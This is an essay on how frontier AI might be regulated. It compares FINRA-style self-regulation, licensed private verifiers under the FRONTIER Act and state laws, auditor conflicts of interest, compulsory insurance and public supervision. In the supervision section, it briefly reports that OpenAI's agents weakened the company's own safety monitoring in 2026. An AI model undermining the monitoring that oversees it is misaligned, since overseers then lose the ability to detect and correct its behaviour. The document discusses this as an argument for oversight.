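In 1938, Congress allowed brokers to form an industry-funded regulator supervised by the SEC. They set up the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), which became FINRA in 2007 after merging with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange. Nearly every firm that trades securities for the public has to join, so expulsion usually puts a firm out of business. Members fund FINRA through fees based on their revenue, staff and trading.

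FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry, according to *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026). A public governor may not have a material business relationship with a member firm. Member firms elect seven of the industry governors, and three of those seats are for small firms.

Rule 4111 shows how FINRA makes a rule. Some small brokerages hired salespeople with long records of misconduct, then closed without paying the compensation customers had won. In May 2019 FINRA published a draft rule and asked for comments. It filed a revised version with the SEC in November 2020. The SEC took its own comments and approved the rule in July 2021, and the rule took effect in January 2022. FINRA now compares each firm's record of complaints and penalties with the records of similar-sized firms every year. It can label the worst firms "restricted" and make them set aside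 money they cannot withdraw without its permission.

FINRA did not restrict any firm in the rule's first year. Kahn (2026) reports in *A FINRA for AI?* that SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises lawyers in securities cases, found at least 13 firms that it thought should have been restricted. SLCG had only public information, so FINRA may have known of good reasons not to restrict some of them. The rule also took more than two and a half years to go from first draft to taking effect. One of the main arguments for an SRO is that industry can write rules faster than a government agency, but several generations of AI models appeared in less time than this rule took.

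Disciplinary cases begin with FINRA's enforcement staff, who bring a complaint before a hearing panel. The losing side can appeal to a council within FINRA. A firm that loses there can go to the SEC and then to a federal appeals court.

Alpine Securities, a broker in Salt Lake City, challenged this system in court. In 2019 FINRA's staff accused it of raising customers' account fees from $100 a year to $5,000 a month and of taking their securities. A FINRA panel ordered Alpine's expulsion in 2022 and told it to stop the practices immediately. Alpine appealed, which put the expulsion on hold. In 2023 the staff accused Alpine of ignoring the order to stop and began a faster proceeding, under which it could have been expelled before the SEC reviewed the case. Alpine sued, and in November 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington barred FINRA from expelling it until the SEC had a chance to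 review the decision.

### The limits on private power

The court relied on the private nondelegation doctrine, under which Congress may not give government power to a private body unless a public agency keeps control of it. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the larger coal producers, together with miners' representatives, set hours and wages for the rest of the industry. Four years later, it upheld a scheme in which coal producers proposed prices and a government commission made the final decision.

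The most useful recent cases come from horse racing. In 2020 Congress let a private authority write and enforce safety rules for racetracks, and gave the Federal Trade Commission little power to change them. An appeals court held this unconstitutional in November 2022, and within weeks Congress let the commission rewrite the rules. The same court then accepted the authority's rulemaking but ruled against its enforcement powers in 2024. Two other appeals courts upheld those powers. In June 2025 the Supreme Court told all three courts to reconsider.

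An SRO for AI would therefore need a supervisor with real power over both rules and penalties. Thomas would require the supervisor to approve every rule and hear appeals, and would give it the power to punish developers directly. But an official who can rewrite a private body's rules can also change them to suit the White House. To limit that danger, Thomas would let the supervisor change rules only on listed subjects, require it to publish its reasons and let courts settle disputes.

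### What happened at the NASD and on the power grid

Government supervision did not prevent the worst failure of the NASD, FINRA's predecessor. In *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?* (1994), the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz studied 100 heavily traded stocks on Nasdaq, which the NASD then ran. Dealers quoted prices in eighths of a dollar, but for 70 of the stocks they almost never used odd eighths. This kept the gap between their buying and selling prices, from which they profited, at 25 cents or more.

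The SEC reported in August 1996 that the NASD had failed to investigate the practice properly and that dealers had too much influence over its rules and discipline. It censured the NASD, which agreed to spend an extra $100 million on enforcement over five years and to give at least half its board seats to people from outside the industry. The public majority on FINRA's board originated in that settlement.

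The SEC had supervised the NASD for more than half a century by then, but it was two academics who exposed the practice, by studying price data. Outsiders could not do the same with frontier AI today, because developers keep most of their test results and internal logs private. If an SRO published such data, after removing anything dangerous, outsiders could more easily detect a similar failure by the SRO.

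The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets standards for the power grid, began as a voluntary body in 1968. In August 2003 a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, and investigators found that companies had broken NERC's voluntary standards. Congress made the standards enforceable in 2005, under the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC). The grid standards had been voluntary for nearly forty years, and most of the AI proposals also start with voluntary testing.

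FERC can order NERC to propose a standard on a particular subject but cannot write one itself. This worked well after gunmen damaged a California substation in 2013. FERC gave NERC 90 days to propose rules against physical attacks, and NERC met the deadline. It worked badly for cold weather. After a freeze disabled power plants across Texas and the Southwest in February 2011, staff of FERC and NERC recommended better winter protection. But FERC did not approve NERC's first binding standards on preparing plants for cold weather until August 2021, six months after a far worse storm cut power to more than 4.5 million homes and businesses in Texas and killed more than 200 people.

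NERC's draft standards normally need two-thirds support in a weighted ballot, in which the companies that must pay for the changes have a large say. Thomas would let the agency supervising an AI SRO set a deadline for a rule, as FERC can, and write the rule itself if the SRO's proposal was inadequate, as the SEC can. Developers would then have a reason to propose a serious rule.

### The 2026 proposals

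Thomas, a Harvard Law School graduate who has worked at the White House budget office, first suggested an SRO for AI in April. Google adopted the idea in June under the name "FARO". Its white paper describes a system in which each country would eventually test its own companies' models and recognize other countries' approvals. On 14 July Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published his own version. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* reports that he wanted the body to be working by the end of the year and able to coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if the dangers grew.

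Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a government plan. According to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), the plan was meant to satisfy both AI companies, which disliked the improvised restrictions on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, and Wall Street firms worried about cyberattacks. By September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning their own body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

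| | Thomas | Hassabis | Bessent plan | Companies' own authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board | Independent majority; developers elect the rest | Independent majority, with industry, government and open-source members | Not announced | Not announced |
| Funding | Levy on computing providers | Frontier developers | Undecided in July | Not announced |
| Design of tests | SRO's technical staff, with engineers on loan from developers | The body, with government agencies and national laboratories | AI and financial companies would help set standards; tests undecided | The authority would set standards for testing |
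| Power to stop a release | Models must pass before use; supervisor can suspend them later | None at first; later a pass is compulsory for US release | Undecided in July | Not announced |
| Government supervisor | A new agency built from CAISI | Federal government | SEC in July; a Treasury official by September | None |

The table has no column for Google's FARO because its published structure is the same as FINRA's. Thomas notes that none of the earlier proposals explained who would check compliance or what would happen if a developer disputed a finding.

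The idea had unusually wide support at first. Kahn reports praise from Altman, Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella, and even Sacks preferred it to direct government regulation. A draft executive order circulated inside the administration but had stalled by late August, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* and Hess's *US still pinning down AI approach* (2026). The planned supervisor had also changed. By mid-September, Gadinis wrote, the body was to report to a Treasury official. That week Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

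OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body that grew out of Hassabis's proposal (Digital Journal, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Less than two weeks later, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) summarized reports that the three companies hoped to launch the body, without government oversight, by the end of the year or early in 2027. The body would set standards for testing models and reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. Congress has not passed the law that Thomas's full design needs.

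The companies still cite FINRA as a model but have dropped the SEC's role. They may have had little choice once the executive order stalled, and a voluntary body could still develop useful tests. But without a law behind it, the authority cannot compel Meta or xAI to join, and members can leave if they dislike a ruling.

### Fees, tests and seats

Dependence on industry money is the most common criticism of a self-regulatory organization (SRO). Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy compare SROs to the credit-rating agencies in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Those agencies lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. Companies paid them to rate their bonds and could switch to an agency that rated more generously. The comparison is only partly fair, because a developer could not switch to another SRO if membership were compulsory. A few large members might still threaten to cut the SRO's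 budget.

Thomas would therefore raise the money from companies that sell computing power, which would pass the cost on to all their customers. If the SRO employed 200 engineers at his benchmark of $1 million each, and five developers split the $200 million bill equally, each would control a fifth of the budget. A 0.1 percent levy on $200 billion of computing sales would raise the same amount, and a developer could withhold money only by buying less computing. The law would set upper and lower limits on the rate.

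Google would be one of the largest payers. Because it builds models as well as selling computing, the law would have to decide whether the levy covered the computing it uses itself.

Nguyen and colleagues go further and want no industry money to fund the specifications that define "safe" and "tested". Developers would pay for shared testing equipment, and public-interest organizations would run the evaluations. This would limit developers' influence over the specifications more than Thomas's levy would, but somebody else would have to fund them every year, and Congress or a foundation can withdraw money too. Payers have influence because they can stop paying, so a compulsory levy deals with much of the problem.

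A levy does not stop developers from shaping the tests. An engineer on loan to the SRO knows which tests her employer's model would fail, and she will probably return to that employer. Thomas would at least separate the staff who design tests from those who audit companies. He would also license the safety officers inside each developer who sign off on evaluations, so that they have a professional reputation of their own to protect.

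Testers also need access to the models. Nguyen and colleagues point out that companies grant it one release at a time, at their own discretion and under non-disclosure agreements. They propose multi-year agreements that would tie funding and access together and cover models that a company uses only internally. Under Hassabis's voluntary first phase, developers would still grant access at their own discretion. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, says in Kahn's *A FINRA for AI?* that there must be a precise plan for moving to compulsory rules.

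An independent majority on the board gives less protection than it appears to. With 12 public and 10 industry governors, a motion needs 12 votes to pass, so industry governors who vote together need only two public governors to join them. Nguyen and colleagues describe a related worry, "composition drift", in which public members' conflicts of interest gradually move a board away from the public's priorities.

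Thomas's method of choosing independent governors could make this worse. A candidate would need separate majorities of the sitting independent governors and the industry governors. He reasons that independent governors need the industry's respect. But the rule would let developers veto each of the people meant to outvote them, and they could use it to keep out anyone with a record of being tough. An outside appointments panel with industry members in a minority would avoid this.

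Accounting offers another model. According to Gadinis, the SEC refused to recognize an international standards board that the accounting profession had set up until the board cut its ties with the industry. From 2001, its members worked full-time and gave up their posts at accounting firms. Later, a group of public regulators gained a veto over appointments to the board, but no power over its rules.

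The large developers could also use an SRO to keep out new competitors. Thomas would have developers elect their representatives so that no company was guaranteed a seat, and he would let start-ups vote. He would have the supervisor define "frontier developer", because members could otherwise define it to suit themselves. For now he would set the threshold at 10^26 training operations, despite the weaknesses of that measure.

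Foreign companies would have to obey the SRO's rules without a vote, so American developers would have a commercial reason to favour rules that were hard on Chinese rivals. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, also compete with the American developers' products. Thomas gives the rules for these models to the supervisor instead of the SRO, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest.

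Even a well-designed SRO could be too lenient. FINRA's former enforcement chief, Brad Bennett, has complained that some large brokerages find its fines cheaper than obeying the rules. Under Thomas's plan, the SRO would mostly order extra tests or closer monitoring, and the supervisor would handle large fines and suspensions. That would give major responsibilities to an agency built from CAISI, whose director resigned in July after about three months, according to Kahn. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...*, accepts a narrow role for SROs but argues that they cannot replace public oversight.

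### When competitors agree to slow down

American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. If the leading developers agreed to delay their next models, customers would wait longer for better products and might pay more for the existing ones. Good intentions would not necessarily protect the developers. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by saying low bids led to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was dangerous and said they should take that argument to Congress.

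Companies can also use safety standards to shut out rivals. In the 1980s, makers of steel conduit for electrical wiring packed a meeting of a private fire-safety association with new members, who voted to keep plastic conduit out of its widely used code. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that the manufacturers could be sued for this. AI developers might use a similar vote to exclude open-weight models.

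On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Amodei had already asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one. The subscribers will have to show that the companies made an agreement, because courts do not treat similar public statements as proof of one. An agreement would be easier to show in a challenge to a standards authority, because its members' commitments would be written down.

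Many shared standards would probably survive an antitrust challenge. Courts usually weigh a standard's benefits against its effect on competition, and a shared test of whether models help with biological weapons leaves companies free to compete on everything else. A joint decision to hold back new models for six months would be much harder to defend. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the experts who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

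Government supervision can protect an industry-funded regulator from antitrust liability, as it has in the securities industry for decades. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Supreme Court held that investors could not use antitrust law to challenge the exchange's fixed commissions, because Congress had given the SEC power over them. Thomas proposes adding an explicit exception for safety coordination to the law. In the meantime, he suggests, the president could use the Defense Production Act, which can shield government-sponsored voluntary agreements. The authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning would have neither protection, so coordinating a slowdown, a power Hassabis considered important, would carry more antitrust risk than using its other powers.

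## Private auditors hired by the developers

Every developer would answer to the same self-regulatory organization (SRO), so a slow or timid SRO would not lose business to a competitor. Other proposals would license several private bodies to compete for the work of overseeing developers. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, first suggested this for AI in 2019, calling it "regulatory markets".

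### A market for regulation

Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, start from two weaknesses in existing regulation. Legislatures cannot turn their aims into technical rules fast enough to keep up with AI. If they leave the rules to industry standards bodies, private companies end up deciding how much risk people should accept in exchange for the benefits of AI, a choice that should belong to citizens. Their plan would divide the work:

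1. The government sets an outcome, such as a maximum rate of fraudulent transactions.
2. Private regulators apply for licences and show that their methods achieve it.
3. Each company the law covers must buy the services of a licensed regulator.
4. The government audits the private regulators and can withdraw their licences.

For example, a private regulator of banks might build software that automatically samples their transactions. Hadfield and Clark expect competition to drive investment in such tools, which they think governments are unlikely to build. They accept that the model will not work everywhere. Clark works for an AI developer that would be one of the private regulators' customers.

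Ball proposed a voluntary version, which he calls private governance. A developer could opt in to oversight by a government-authorized private body and, in return, gain protection from lawsuits over harm customers caused by misusing its models. The offer would appeal most to developers that worry about being sued, so a reckless company with few assets might stay out. Victims of misuse would also lose a defendant who could afford to pay them. Fathom, a nonprofit where Ball was then a fellow, turned the idea into model legislation, according to AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. The private bodies in these bills are called independent verification organizations (IVOs).

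### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed plan for IVOs is a federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), or H.R. 9925. It has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors and went to committee on 23 July, according to LegiScan's bill-tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

The bill covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, or started to, and sorts them by their finances over the previous three years:

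| Category | Revenue | Spending on AI development | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Annual audit |
| Very large | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Annual audit, and an IVO report at least every six months |

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise these thresholds but not lower them. If developers learned to train dangerous models with less computing power, officials could not extend the law to cover them.

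The annual auditor would check whether a developer followed its own safety framework and whether it had put senior staff with real authority in charge of compliance. Because a company can fully comply with a weak framework, the IVO would judge whether the framework and safeguards were good enough. Under the bill's standard, a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, defined as the risk that it contributes to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. IVOs would also cover models that a company used only internally.

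Developers would have to give annual auditors and IVOs access to the records, staff and systems they reasonably needed. Developers could require annual auditors to work on their premises and could restrict note-taking. Any restrictions on an IVO would have to be narrower, and the IVO would have to describe them in its report.

The IVO would send that report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, which would make it harder for the developer to get the wording changed first. The developer would have 14 days to explain what it would fix, and the IVO would then have seven days to say whether that was enough. The public would get a summary and a redacted copy. An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary, but not the IVO, could then suspend the model. A developer that broke these rules could be fined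 up to $1 million per day for each violation.

Neither the annual auditor nor the developer could have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay could not depend on its findings. For IVOs, the bill leaves the detailed conflict-of-interest rules to the Under Secretary, who could license only applicants that had shown their independence from the AI industry. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence of an IVO that lost its independence, seriously departed from its approved plan or failed to keep up with the technology. An IVO would also lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had reported the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. Anthropic's leaked draft would not have required evaluators to have a licence.

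However, the developer would choose and pay both its auditor and its IVO.

### Illinois, Connecticut and California

Illinois has passed a law, SB 315, that requires annual audits from January 2028. It has similar bans on financial interests and result-linked pay, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the auditor must check that the developer is complying with the law and has adequate internal controls for doing so. California and New York don't require independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). They only ask developers to describe how they use outside assessors.

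The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026) lets the state's consumer protection department approve up to five IVOs in a pilot from October 2027 to March 2031. A company whose model passes can use that as evidence if someone sues it over a type of injury or property damage that the IVO checked for. It cannot use the evidence against the state, and cannot use it at all if it misled the IVO or failed to make a required correction. Fathom, which campaigns for IVOs, welcomed the law and noted that Virginia had ordered a study of the idea.

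California's SB 813, which Fathom backed, would have shielded developers from liability if they met the standards of a private body accredited by the state attorney general. The bill failed in 2026.

| Scheme | Participation | What the private body judges | Main incentive for developers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act audit | Compulsory | Whether the developer follows its own framework | Fines | Bill |
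| FRONTIER Act IVO | Compulsory | Whether the framework and safeguards are adequate | Fines, and possible suspension of a model | Bill |
| Illinois SB 315 | Compulsory | Compliance with the law, and internal controls | Fines | Audits begin in 2028 |
| Connecticut pilot | Voluntary | Whether a model meets the IVO's standards | Useful evidence in some lawsuits | Begins in October 2027 |
| California SB 813 | Voluntary | Whether the developer meets the private body's standards | Shield from liability | Failed |

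Hadfield and Clark also want government to set the outcomes, but in Connecticut's pilot each applicant proposes its own definition of an acceptable level of risk, which officials then approve or reject. The FRONTIER Act sets a general standard but would leave IVOs to propose the measurements that make it concrete. Under both schemes, private bodies could therefore still make some of the decisions about risk that regulatory markets were supposed to give to the public.

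### When a soft report pays

A ban on result-linked pay stops a developer from paying extra for a favourable report, but it can still hire a different auditor next year. Let L be the future profit that an auditor expects to lose by writing an honest, critical report. Let p be the chance that somebody discovers a softened report, and P the penalty if they do. An auditor who cares only about money will soften the report when

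L > p × P.

Suppose an IVO has two clients, each worth $40 million in future profit, and finds a serious weakness at one of them. An honest report would raise its chance of losing that client by 50 percentage points, so the expected loss from reporting honestly, L, is $20 million. If the IVO softens the report, there is a 10 percent chance that the regulator finds out and revokes its licence. Losing the licence would mean losing both clients, worth $80 million in total, so the expected penalty for softening the report is only $8 million.

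| Situation | Expected cost of honesty | Expected cost of a soft report | Which pays better |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | $20 million | $8 million | Soft report |
| Chance of detection rises to 30 percent | $20 million | $24 million | Honesty |
| Detection also brings a $150 million fine | $20 million | $23 million | Honesty |
| Regulator chooses the auditor, so the client cannot drop it | $0 | $8 million | Honesty |

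With the original 10 percent chance of detection and no fine, the threat of losing its licence would deter an IVO only if it had more than five such clients. Ball and Ramakrishnan counted only five to ten developers in the United States, and fewer would count as "very large" under the FRONTIER Act. An IVO with that many clients would therefore have most of the market, leaving little of the competition that is supposed to improve the service.

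The bill does little to increase the penalty. Its section on IVOs sets fines for developers but none for IVOs, and it protects IVOs from lawsuits over disasters unless their wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Lying to a federal agency is already a crime, but a prosecutor would struggle to prove that a mild phrase in a technical report was a lie.

Many auditors would report honestly even if it cost them money, but others may soften a report without meaning to. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites psychological research suggesting that auditors who are deeply involved in their clients' interests cannot remain impartial. Penalties will do little to deter an auditor who believes her report is accurate.

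### Credit ratings and company accounts

Credit-rating agencies had the same conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis. A federal inquiry found that 83 percent of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. The agencies' forecasts of house prices were also badly wrong, so the downgrades alone do not prove that fees corrupted the ratings.

Duflo and colleagues cite two studies that provide more direct evidence. Griffin and Tang found that at one agency, an internal monitoring team judged complex debt securities more accurately than the team that dealt with clients. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The gap between the two agencies' ratings was wider when the agency paid by companies seemed to have more business at stake, as the formula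 predicts.

In 2010 the US Senate voted to have an independent board assign credit rating agencies to certain securities. The final law required the SEC to study the idea first, and the SEC never adopted it.

In 2000 the audit firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing Enron, an energy company, and another $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding huge debts. In 2002 Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a nonprofit supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission, to inspect auditors and punish bad work. Listed companies pay most of its budget through a compulsory fee.

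The PCAOB makes bad audits more likely to be detected and raises the penalty for them, but companies still choose their auditors. Three former SEC chairmen wanted Congress to make companies change auditors regularly, but it did not. Inspections seem to help. Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) studied foreign companies listed in the United States, some of whose auditors worked in countries that barred PCAOB inspectors. The auditors whom the PCAOB could inspect were more likely to warn that a client might fail. Even so, PCAOB inspectors found that auditors lacked enough evidence for their opinions in about 46 percent of the audits they reviewed in 2023. The inspectors deliberately choose riskier audits, so the figure for all audits is probably lower.

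PCAOB staff also leaked lists of upcoming inspections to KPMG, one of the largest audit firms, which had hired some of their former colleagues. KPMG then reviewed and improved its paperwork for those audits. The SEC fined it $50 million in 2019. An audit firm that knows which of its audits inspectors will check can neglect the others.

### The Gujarat experiment

Duflo and colleagues tested what happens when auditors no longer depend on the companies they audit. They worked with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the most polluting factories there had been required to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions three times and report to the regulator.

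The system had more safeguards than most of the AI proposals. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years and could not audit the same factory more than three years in a row. The regulator could strike off any auditor who filed a false report, and could close a factory that broke the rules or cut off its water and electricity.

Even so, regulators, auditors and factories all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. A proper audit of a typical textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were evidently skipping some measurements.

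The experiment covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. About half kept the old system. For the others, which the researchers chose at random, they made four changes:

- They assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- They paid every auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the measurements without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
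- In the second year, they paid auditors according to how well their figures matched the repeat measurements. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also repeated measurements at some of the factories under the old system. For airborne particles, auditors had reported 7 percent of readings as over the legal limit, but the engineers found that 59 percent were. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit, compared with 19 percent of the engineers'. Across all pollutants, auditors had falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as legal.

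Under the new system, auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report an illegal reading as legal. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported higher pollution at factories assigned to them than at factories that had hired them. The improvement therefore did not come simply from better auditors joining the experiment.

About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories under the new system, with the largest reductions among the worst polluters. Factories probably cut pollution because the regulator punished serious violations once it had evidence of them. It had cut off water or electricity at about a tenth of the factories in the year before the study.

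Some false reporting continued under the new system. Auditors put 39 percent of particle readings just under the limit, while the engineers found only 14 percent there. The experiment introduced the changes together, so we cannot tell from it how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues have weaker, non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped in its own right. They think the parts depend on one another. For example, a factory could still bribe an auditor it had not chosen if nobody checked the readings.

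Duflo and colleagues caution that the results may not apply to other industries. One important difference between frontier AI and pollution is that two competent testers can disagree about whether a model would give a novice meaningful help with a weapon, whereas two engineers with the same equipment should get similar readings from the same chimney. A regulator that paid AI auditors for matching a second tester's opinion might only teach them to agree with each other.

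### Choosing, paying and checking AI auditors

Assigning auditors deals with the conflict of interest more directly than any other remedy, because an honest auditor no longer risks losing the client. The regulator could choose among auditors with the right skills and no ties to the developer's rivals, rather than assigning them completely at random, and keep each in place for a fixed term of several years. It could also give more work to those with the best records, so that auditors competed on accuracy instead of on pleasing developers. This competition would preserve much of what Hadfield and Clark want from a market.

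Having the regulator assign auditors also has drawbacks. If there were only two or three competent auditors, the regulator would have little choice. Developers would have to open their most valuable secrets to a firm they had not picked. The official who assigned auditors could also reward lenient ones, which could merely move the conflict of interest into government. Publishing the assignment method and each auditor's record would make such favours easier to spot.

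A central fund would be simpler to set up. The FRONTIER Act already provides for a fee on large developers, though only to cover the cost of registering them. A larger compulsory fee could pay auditors enough to do thorough work. But pooling the money achieves little if developers still choose their auditors, because an auditor who loses a client still loses the fee.

The FRONTIER Act usefully lets the Under Secretary order an extra assessment to "reproduce or validate" an earlier one, but it does not set a minimum number of these checks or require another IVO to do them. Requiring a different body to repeat one in five assessments, chosen at random, would come closer to what worked in Gujarat. Government testers could do some of these checks if they had their own access.

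Planting flaws might compensate for the lack of an objective measurement. Duflo and colleagues mention a theory by the economist David Rahman, in which an employer sometimes changes the conditions on purpose to see whether the inspector reports it. Similarly, an AI regulator could give auditors a test model in which researchers had hidden a dangerous ability. Auditors who missed it would get less work. This would measure how well auditors find known kinds of problems, but they might still miss new ones.

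What a regulator rewards also matters. In *Both Eyes Open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) found that paying auditors for every violation they find can fail. In their game-theory model, private regulators first decide whether to invest in good testing. AI companies see that choice and then decide whether to take safety precautions. If good testing makes unsafe companies likely enough to be caught, the companies take precautions and the regulator finds no violations to be paid for.

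Suppose good testing costs a regulator $1 million more per company than careless testing, and the government offers $2 million either for catching a violation or for not missing one.

| Payment rule | Profit from good testing | Profit from careless testing |
|---|---|---|
| Pay only for violations caught | −$1 million, as companies behave safely | $0, as it catches nothing |
| Pay unless the regulator missed a violation | +$1 million | $0, as it missed violations |

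Under the first rule, which Bova and colleagues call a bounty, good regulators lose money when they succeed in deterring unsafe behaviour. The second, a "vigilant incentive", rewards them for it. But the government has to find what careless regulators missed, so it needs capable testers of its own. Bova and colleagues also warn that paying regulators too much can lead to overregulation where the risks are low.

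The model is an abstraction with 50 companies and 50 regulators, far more than frontier AI has. It also matches companies with regulators instead of letting them choose, so it leaves out the temptation to shop for a lenient one. Its logic still supports the FRONTIER Act's rule that an IVO should lose its licence for missing a problem but not for reporting one that the developer then ignored.

### Compulsory insurance

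AI Frontiers suggests replacing the IVO model with a law that requires developers to buy insurance against the harm they cause. An insurer that overlooks a danger has to pay for the resulting accident, even if no official discovers that its inspection was careless. The insurer can also charge a risky developer more, demand changes or refuse coverage, and a developer without coverage could not legally operate.

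The main objection is that insurers do not yet know what to charge. Suppose five developers all have the same yearly chance of a major accident, either 1 percent or 3 percent. The chance of ten years without an accident would be about 60 percent at the lower rate and 22 percent at the higher one. An accident-free decade would therefore be weak evidence about which rate was correct, and by then the models would have changed completely. Insurers also like to spread their risk over many unrelated customers, but a flaw in one popular model could harm thousands of businesses at once.

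Insurers have covered new and dangerous technologies by relying on engineers' judgement and adding a wide safety margin to their premiums. But they have needed help with the largest risks. When American companies began building nuclear power plants in the 1950s, private insurers would cover only $60 million per accident. In 1957 Congress promised up to $500 million more in public money and capped the industry's total liability at the combined amount.

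Any cap on payouts also limits the losses an insurer has reason to worry about, much as limited liability does for shareholders. An insurer whose policy pays at most $5 billion has a strong reason to look for dangers that could cause about that much damage, but little extra reason to look for the very worst ones.

Insurance works only if developers are liable for the harm. A liability shield like the one in SB 813 would spare insurers many of the claims that give them a reason to inspect.

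## A public agency with its own inspectors

Under the FRONTIER Act, officials would have to rely on evidence that a private verifier had gathered when deciding whether to suspend a dangerous model. A public agency with its own inspectors could look for the danger itself and order the developer to deal with it. Officials have worked this way in banks and nuclear power plants for decades, with some serious failures.

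### Supervision and fixed rules

This kind of oversight is known as supervision. Peter Wills, in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, defines it by the power to gather information and discretion over what to do with it. Under his plan, a law would forbid companies from certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless they submitted to supervision. Developers would send officials regular reports on their work, safety measures and test results. Officials could also request more information, read internal documents, interview employees at all levels and observe meetings.

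At first, supervisors might mostly pass good safety practices from one developer to another. If they found a serious risk, they could require changes to a model or delay its release, and in extreme cases revoke the developer's licence. A company that was open about its problems could expect gentler treatment, which would give it a reason to volunteer information.

Wills prefers supervision to fixed rules because AI changes quickly and many of its worst risks are still speculative. A legislature that writes detailed rules now may restrict harmless work and miss the real danger. In 2026, OpenAI's agents weakened the company's safety monitoring, and few lawmakers in 2024 would have thought to write a rule about that. A supervisor who read about it in a weekly report could have started asking questions that day. Under fixed rules, a company also knows exactly which tests it has to pass, so it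 can prepare for those and neglect everything else.

Supervisors could also watch models that a company uses only internally. Rules tied to a public release don't cover these models, and customers can't sue over them.

Wills concedes that giving officials discretion is dangerous. They might treat companies arbitrarily, or use their powers so vigorously that they block useful work. Companies might not know what the law requires of them. The agency could take on so much that it neglected the gravest risks, and its files would attract hackers. He also expects supervisors to be tempted to defer to the industry, especially when it can pay them far more than the government does. He thinks careful design can control all these problems.

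In his longer article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* (2025), Wills argues that governments should use supervision only where no other approach can achieve their aim, where the aim matters more than the risks of giving officials discretion, and where supervision could work. He believes frontier AI meets all three conditions. The first is hard to prove while laws such as California's SB 53 are so new, though the case is strong for models that developers use only internally.

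### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has stationed inspectors at American nuclear plants since the late 1970s, and most sites have at least two. The inspectors have offices at the plant, visit the control room, watch maintenance work and read the operator's records of faults. Federal rules give them the same access as regular employees and forbid the operator's staff to warn one another that an inspector is coming.

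The NRC grades inspectors' findings by their importance for safety, from green through white and yellow to red. Worse or repeated findings bring more inspections and meetings with senior officials, and the commission can order a plant to shut down. A long-standing policy normally limits inspectors to seven years at one site so that they do not come to see the plant's staff as colleagues.

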